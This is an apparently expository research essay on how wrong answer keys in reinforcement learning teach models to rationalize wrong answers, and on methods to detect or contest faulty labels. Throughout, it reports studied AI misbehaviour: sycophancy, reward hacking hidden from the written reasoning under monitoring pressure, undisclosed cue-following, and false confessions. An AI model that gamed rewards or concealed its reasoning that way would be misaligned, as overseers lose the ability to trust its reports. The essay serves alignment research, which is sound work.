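If a student's suggestion makes a model answer 48, developers can ask the question again without the suggestion. In bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first answers the question without a biasing cue. The developers then add a cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original response. The method needs no answer key, so errors in a key can't affect the training.

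Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind, along with a version that works on activations, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They first ran an experiment without any training. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted users' wrong suggestions on 49% of multiple-choice questions. When the researchers replaced its activations on the question with those recorded from the same question without the suggestion, it resisted 86% of the time. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the rate to 65%. So most of the sycophancy came from how the suggestion changed the model's processing of the prompt, before it wrote anything.

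They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash either to repeat the plain response or to reproduce the plain activations. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. In two 27-billion-parameter models, training on the plain responses raised accuracy slightly. Training on responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of each model's own current responses gave worse results almost everywhere.

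This is the best evidence that a consistency check can reduce sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about rationalization, because the researchers ran Gemini with its reasoning turned off and scored the models' choice of answer rather than their arguments for it.

Nor does it help if the model's plain answer is wrong. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four such methods on five models, measures the effect of a cue this way:

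effect = chance of the suggested answer with the cue − chance of it without the cue

Suppose a model answers 48 in 70% of cases when a student suggests it and in 10% otherwise. The suggestion adds 60 points, and consistency training could remove most of that effect. A model that has learned from a faulty answer key might answer 48 in 95% of cases with the suggestion and 90% without, a difference of only 5 points. Consistency training would then teach the model to keep giving the wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues note that their method, unlike an earlier one that used correct labels, also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

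There is also a risk of concealment. The model wrote its original response before anyone added a cue, so the response never mentions one. A model that learns to imitate it may stop mentioning cues faster than it stops following them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) looks for a way to do consistency training that limits obfuscation, and cites work by Africa and Mani showing that such training can make existing misalignment worse. (Other researchers reward a model for admitting that a cue influenced it, which is closer to training it to contest a label.)

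In ordinary RLVR, the prompt contains no suggestion to remove, but the method might still work if the wrong labels share a recognizable source. If all the faulty triangle problems have a distinctive layout, a developer could retype some of them in a plain format and see whether the model goes back to answering 24. If it does, training it to give the plain-format answer in both formats should weaken the habit. The developer would first have to suspect the layout, and would then have to avoid training on the faulty key again, because the reward would bring the habit back.

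### A good excuse passes every check

Suppose wrong labels have taught a model to treat every question like the triangle one as if it were about a parallelogram. All eight of its attempts give 48. Each argument leads to 48, and the model was unlikely to give that answer before making the argument. It also answers 48 with or without a student's suggestion. All three comparisons miss the error because none of them checks the argument against geometry.

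*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this may matter in practice. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten leading models to produce something and then judge it. For example, a model might rewrite a question so that "none of the above" was correct, then answer it. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions.

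The result is a correlation across only ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes errors. Within a single model, being more consistent about a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. Some models may look consistent because they tend to approve of whatever they are shown, a possibility that Mancoridis and Hitzig say needs more work to separate out. The correlation also weakened a lot when they left out one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that approves of its own incomplete reasoning would also be a poor judge of its own rationalizations.

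An outside judge would be better, provided it solves the problem independently instead of checking whether the argument is consistent. But that is a test of correctness, and a developer with a reliable test of correctness could have used it to check the labels.

### When training scores the reasoning

A program could read the reasoning and penalize whatever looks suspicious. A result in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, suggests how this could go wrong (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

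Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in training, talk of hacking stayed about level, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

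Nearly two thirds of the hacks still came with some mention, so the reasoning was still of some use. The training pressure in that run may also have been very different from Yu and colleagues' bonus for reasoning that matters. But any score that depends on the reasoning rewards a model for writing whatever scores well, and on a mislabeled problem the most useful text may score badly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the area was 24 and that it kept answering 48. A program that checks whether reasoning and answer agree would give that a lower score than a smooth argument about a parallelogram. Training on those scores would remove the evidence that the label was wrong without correcting the label.

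## Can models be trained to flag or contest a label?

When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the area was 24 but that it kept answering 48, it gave its developers a good reason to check the label. A model could do this on purpose, though ordinary training doesn't encourage it. It could contest the label by answering 24 and saying that the expected answer appears to be wrong, or it could answer 48 and flag the problem as suspicious.

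### An objection earns nothing

Suppose the label is 48. An outcome reward would treat these four responses as follows:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers 24 | 0 |
| Answers 24 and says that a key listing 48 has left out the half | 0 |
| Argues for a parallelogram and answers 48 | 1 |
| Says that the area is 24 and the key is probably wrong, but answers 48 | 1 |

A model trained on outcome rewards earns nothing extra for flagging or contesting a label. It also can't see the label, so it can only object to what it guesses the label is. To let it contest the actual label, the developer would have to reveal the label after the attempt and ask for a reply.

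*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models admit that an attempt has failed, a similar behaviour that the reward ignores. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already did this and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle in 20 separate runs, rewarding only solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. The average admission rate stayed close to its starting level. Outcome rewards did not reliably remove the habit, but whether a run preserved it depended largely on chance. Even a change in how the computer rounded the same calculations could make a run turn out differently.

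The updates also had a small bias against honesty. An admission of failure always accompanies a failed attempt, so its words get a negative advantage when other attempts in the group succeed. An objection to a wrong label would be penalized in the same way, because it accompanies an answer that scores zero. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the words of the admission from this penalty raised the rate of admissions by 19 percentage points on average.

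Training a model to give answers it disbelieves may also worsen its behaviour on other tasks. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate harmless but wrong answers. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The trained models gave wrong answers when answering in their own words, but still favoured the true ones when choosing from a list. When the researchers instead changed single facts, misalignment was generally highest in the models that still internally represented the true fact most strongly.

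A model that can work out that the area is 24 but learns to answer 48 has a similar conflict, and letting it contest the label might reduce the harm. But the study didn't test that, and it trained its models to imitate only wrong answers, whereas the large majority of answers in a real answer key are correct.

### Admitting the influence of a hint

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make models open about following hints. They expected that a model which already admitted to using hints would go on admitting it when reinforcement learning rewarded it for using them. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, comes before the reinforcement learning:

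1. The researchers ask Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice questions with and without a cue to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
2. They look for cases where the cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. Claude Sonnet 4 edits the model's reasoning from the plain question so that it openly gives the cued answer because of the cue.
3. The model trains to imitate the edited responses, along with some that resist the cue and some to plain questions.

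The researchers then used GRPO to reward wrong answers. A cue appeared in 90% of the prompts and always pointed to a wrong answer, and only that answer earned the reward. This amounts to training on an answer key whose errors the model can predict. The design follows Chen and colleagues' work on unmentioned hints. The results below are for the five kinds of cue, out of seven, that the researchers left out of the verbalization training.

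| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Share of cue-following responses that admitted it | Unadmitted cue-following, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |
| Consistency training | 1% | 99% |

All three models followed the cues about 99% of the time. Verbalization fine-tuning made the wrong answers much easier to detect, but it didn't stop the model from giving them. Consistency training had looked better before the rewards for wrong answers began, when only 2.5% of responses followed a cue without admitting it, compared with 6% after verbalization fine-tuning. It had taught the model to ignore cues and not to talk about them. The new rewards made the model follow cues, but it still didn't talk about them.

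The admissions also became less useful. Before reinforcement learning, most of them named both the cued answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards, most mentioned only the hint. The model's own answer matters more to someone looking for wrong labels, and "I have a hint that the answer is 48" doesn't reveal that the model had worked out 24.

At first, when an unfamiliar cue had not affected its answer, the model falsely admitted an influence only 3% of the time. Late in training, it admitted an influence almost every time. By then almost every answer did follow a cue, so the habit was accurate in this experiment, but it would be less accurate with an ordinary answer key. Turpin and colleagues also warn that training a model to discuss exploits could lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

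Another of their tests bears on whether wrong labels can teach a general habit. They left three kinds of cue out of the reinforcement learning, but the models still followed them 68% to 72% of the time. The original model had followed cues about 10% of the time, averaged over five cues that included these three. The cued answer changed from question to question, so the models had not just learned to prefer one option. Without verbalization fine-tuning, the model followed the three cues without disclosing it in 63% of all responses to them. Siegel and Turpin, describing the study for Scale AI, write that the reasoning rationalizes the cued answer.

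This is good evidence that rewarding predictable wrong answers can teach a model to give the expected answer when a new kind of cue reveals it. It is weaker evidence about real answer keys, because 90% of the training prompts stated or marked an answer, unlike ordinary RLVR prompts, and all the questions came from the same benchmark.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Verbalization fine-tuning doesn't reward the admission itself once reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions" does reward honesty. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did on the task. The confessions missed relatively little of the models' misbehaviour.

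On the triangle problem, a model could earn a reward of 1 for answering 48 and a separate reward for truthfully reporting that it had calculated 24. The report wouldn't reduce the reward for the answer, and the developer would learn that the label needed checking. But 48 would still earn its reward, so the wrong answer would keep becoming more likely.

The method also needs a way to judge whether a confession is honest. This is easy if the chain of thought contains 24, but hard if the model recalled 48 and the chain of thought doesn't show it. If the model has learned that area is base times height, an honest confession won't flag the label, because the model's own calculation also gives 48.

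In experiments on code, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding a model directly for admitting failure could increase or restore these admissions as long as the model still made them sometimes. Once they had disappeared from its attempts, there was nothing left to reward. A developer who wants honest reports should therefore start rewarding them before training the model for long on labels that may be wrong.

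Another option is to penalize the model on failed attempts for drifting from its starting behaviour. Feng and colleagues tested this with 19 pairs of training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%. In the smaller model, the penalty made the rate of admissions more consistent between runs but not higher, and it reduced accuracy on the puzzles. It might also help less when labels are wrong, because the program counts an answer of 48 as a success, so the penalty would not apply.

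*Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would confess to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. The model falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. A confession is therefore a reason to check a label, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

*Split Personality Training* proposes keeping the honest reporter in a removable set of added weights that stays off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore can't make the model worse at that task, but it also can't make the model's main answers more honest.

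### Telling the model that the wrong answer is wanted

Inoculation prompting is intended to change what a model learns from bad training examples. The developer tells the model in the training prompts to behave in the unwanted way, and leaves that instruction out when people use the model. The model should then learn to behave that way only when told to. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in several settings, including one on sycophancy, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

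Researchers trained Gemma 2B Instruct on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem and asks whether it is right. In training the user was always right, and the model learned to congratulate them before working through the problem. It also learned to agree with users who were wrong. When the researchers added "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts, the model later agreed with false solutions less often, both on these problems and on other tasks. Most of the instructions that reduced this agreement also slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

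Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with false solutions.

All the training answers in that test were correct, so it doesn't show that inoculation can undo the effect of wrong ones. Wichers and colleagues came closer to showing this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by working only for the test case in the prompt. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. But in both tests the model imitated fixed examples, and the researchers left reinforcement learning to future work.

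For an answer key, the instruction might be "Give the answer that the key lists, even if it is wrong". The developer could add it to every problem without knowing which labels were faulty. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance from inoculating clean data, although one model became worse at following other instructions. With this instruction, a model that answered 48 would be following the prompt and wouldn't need an excuse about parallelograms, but it would also be practicing how to predict answer keys.

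That practice might resurface. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but didn't disappear, when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning, as they would in RLVR. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to the inoculation instruction's. A model inoculated with instructions that mention answer keys might therefore be least reliable when a teacher asks it to check an answer key.

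Dubiński and colleagues' results also make it less certain that a large majority of correct labels would protect a model from the wrong ones. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, the models seemed fine in ordinary tests but gave some misaligned answers if the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A bad habit that appears only with one layout of geometry problem could be just as easy to miss.

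### Scoring the model's confidence

A model might also express doubt as a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, after each answer, and rewarded it as follows:

reward = match − (q − match)²

Here, *match* is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, the true chance of a match. That average is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to match. The penalty for misplaced confidence therefore gives it no reason to choose an answer that is sure not to match the label.

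This worked well on correctly graded questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On math problems, the gap was 0.26 after ordinary RLVR and 0.10 with the new reward.

With a faulty key, however, the model learns to predict the key. Suppose it has learned that the key omits the factor of one half in 60% of triangle problems with a certain layout. Giving the wrong answer, 48, with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, while giving the correct answer, 24, with 40% confidence earns 0.16. The reward still favours the wrong answer, and the model's 60% confidence in it is perfectly calibrated to the key.

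Asking for both the chance that the answer is true and the chance that it matches the key would be more informative. A model that gave 24 a 99% chance of being true but a 40% chance of matching the key would be flagging a suspicious label. However, the program could score only the second number, because scoring the first would require someone who knew the right answer.

### Models as label checkers

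Models can already find many wrong labels when asked. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, most of which leading models had disagreed on or missed. It chose its own answer before judging the key, and it flagged 136 questions. A review upheld 125 of the flags, but the review was also model-based, so more than 11 of the flags may have been wrong.

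Agreement among models does not reliably show that a label is wrong. On 94 of the questions that every model missed according to the key, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer. The audit upheld a flag on only 59 of these. Models can share a misconception, so replacing a label with their majority vote is also risky.

Statistical methods can narrow the search for wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to identify suspicious questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had wrong labels or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the paper detected, while other reward models agreed with 38%. The paper suggests that this model was trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. If so,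 it probably learned the mistakes in the benchmark's answer key.

Many of the errors that such checks find are in the grading rather than the labels. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had OpenAI's o1 review 100 questions from GSM8K, and o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. About 30 were invalid, but 93% of those had grading faults and only 3% had wrong keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* found a similar pattern in three sets of questions from public sources. Experts audited 152 questions on which the grading program had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, and only four of the rejections were the model's fault. In two of the sets, most of the errors came from the grading program, which in one case rejected P ÷ (3√6) because the key gave the same value as √6P ÷ 18. A strong model that persistently disagrees with a grader is often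 right, but the developer may need to fix the grading program instead of the label.

The clearest demonstration that model-assisted label checks can improve training comes from medicine. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. GPT-4 had helped produce the original labels. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score without seeing the label, and at least four had to agree on a new label. The researchers concluded that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

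Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of cases, and the old labels matched in 20%. In a controlled experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning on the new labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher on the physicians' cases than one trained on the old labels.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected to false statements less often when a user asked for information than when the user asked them to verify the statement. They also objected less to a claim attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. An answer key has much the same authority as a textbook, so a model that can detect a wrong label may still accept it.

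None of these studies trained a model to contest the label behind its own reward. There appears to be no published experiment that has done so, so we can only work out what such training would need.

### What a successful contest would have to pay

Suppose a model recognizes a triangle problem whose label it expects to be 48. It can answer 48 and earn a reward of 1, or answer 24 and contest the label. An expert audits half of all contests. The model earns 2.2 if the expert upholds its contest, loses 0.5 if the expert rejects it, and earns nothing if nobody audits it.

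If *p* is the model's chance of being right, contesting pays more on average when

0.5 × [2.2p − 0.5(1 − p)] > 1

This simplifies to 2.7p > 2.5, so the model should contest only if it is more than about 93% confident in its own answer. The required confidence depends heavily on how many contests the experts audit and how often they get the answer wrong:

| Share of contests audited | Experts never wrong | Experts wrong 5% of the time | Experts wrong 10% of the time |
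|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| 75% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| 50% | 93% | 97% | never pays |
| 40% | never pays | never pays | never pays |

When half of the contests are audited, a 10% error rate among the experts is enough to make 48 the better choice, even for a model that is certain of 24. In the medical study, the new labels differed from the physicians' answers in about a quarter of the disputed cases. Those cases were unusually difficult, but the disagreement suggests that a second model might not be a good enough judge.

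The training algorithm could also undo the incentive to contest. Suppose one of eight rollouts answers 48, another contests the label, and the other six answer 24 without objecting. If half of contests are audited, by experts who are never wrong, and a successful contest earns 2.2, contesting earns 1.1 on average, slightly more than the 1 for answering 48. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is larger when the contest succeeds. Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, the advantage is about +1.72 for answering 48 and only +1.00 for the contest. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the contest has the slightly higher advantage, +0.84 compared with +0.74. At this audit rate, standard GRPO would favour 48 in such a group however large the reward for a successful contest, because a larger reward also increases the standard deviation. The developer would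 have to audit more contests, about two thirds of them at a reward of 2.2.

### Frivolous contests and the cost of checking

If the model can instead wait until it has been marked wrong, it has no reward to give up, so contesting the label raises its expected reward whenever 2.2*p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 19%. A model that has failed a hard problem would therefore dispute many correct labels. If the experts mistakenly upheld more than 19% of bad contests, disputing every failure would raise its expected reward.

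A heavier penalty would discourage this, but also good contests. For a model that has failed to object only when it is at least 90% confident, the penalty would have to rise from 0.5 to about 20. A model deciding whether to answer 48 or contest the label would then need to be 99% confident before contesting. It might be better to reward contests less if they come after the result, or to have the model commit to its objection before it learns its score.

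Models may also be too quick to blame the grader. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a game in which one of two buttons pays a point. When the reported payments suddenly reverse, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying. A player can't tell which from the reports alone, but one independently verified result settles it. Given such a result, the larger models almost always caught a lying scorekeeper, but they often accused honest ones too. Even when nothing had changed, Qwen2.5-72B did so 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 26%.

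These were older models that had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Still, false positives matter a lot when most labels are right. If 50 of 1,000 labels were wrong, a checker that caught every error but also flagged 26% of the correct labels would flag 297 labels, and only about one in six of those would actually be wrong.

A model may also learn never to object, since that is the right response most of the time when most labels are correct. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to judge whether each sentence of an answer agreed with its source documents and, separately, whether it was true. About 87% of the answers in their data were correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate verdicts on truth made the model worse at finding false sentences. The only version that consistently improved received an extra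 reward for catching false sentences and an extra penalty for missing them. Training a model to contest labels might need a similar bonus, large enough to encourage objections but not so large that it encourages frivolous ones.

Rewarding a model for successfully contesting labels could also teach it to persuade. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned reasonably well to judge whether another model's answers were correct. When its reward instead depended on convincing a judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A model could also get better at winning arguments about labels without getting better at recognizing which labels are wrong. An expert can avoid rewarding persuasion by solving the problem without reading the model's argument, much as the medical researchers hid the original labels.

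Auditing the labels a model contests can be practical. Suppose 100 labels in a set of 10,000 are wrong, and the model contests 80 of them along with 2% of the correct ones. Auditing half of those 278 contests would take 139 checks instead of 10,000, and each check would settle the label for every later attempt at the problem. But the developer would then correct any wrong labels found, and could have found many of the same errors by running a separate checker before training. The main reason to reward contests during training would be to teach the model to flag errors that no one has found.

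To train a model to contest labels, a developer could take labels that experts have already corrected, such as those in Zhu and Kang's database examples, and restore some of the original mistakes. A program with access to both versions could grade every objection, so no case would go unaudited and the developer wouldn't need to pay experts during training. Most of the labels in the set would have to be correct, so that training penalizes frivolous objections. The model might still learn to recognize only the kinds of error in that set, so the test should use wrong labels from a different subject.
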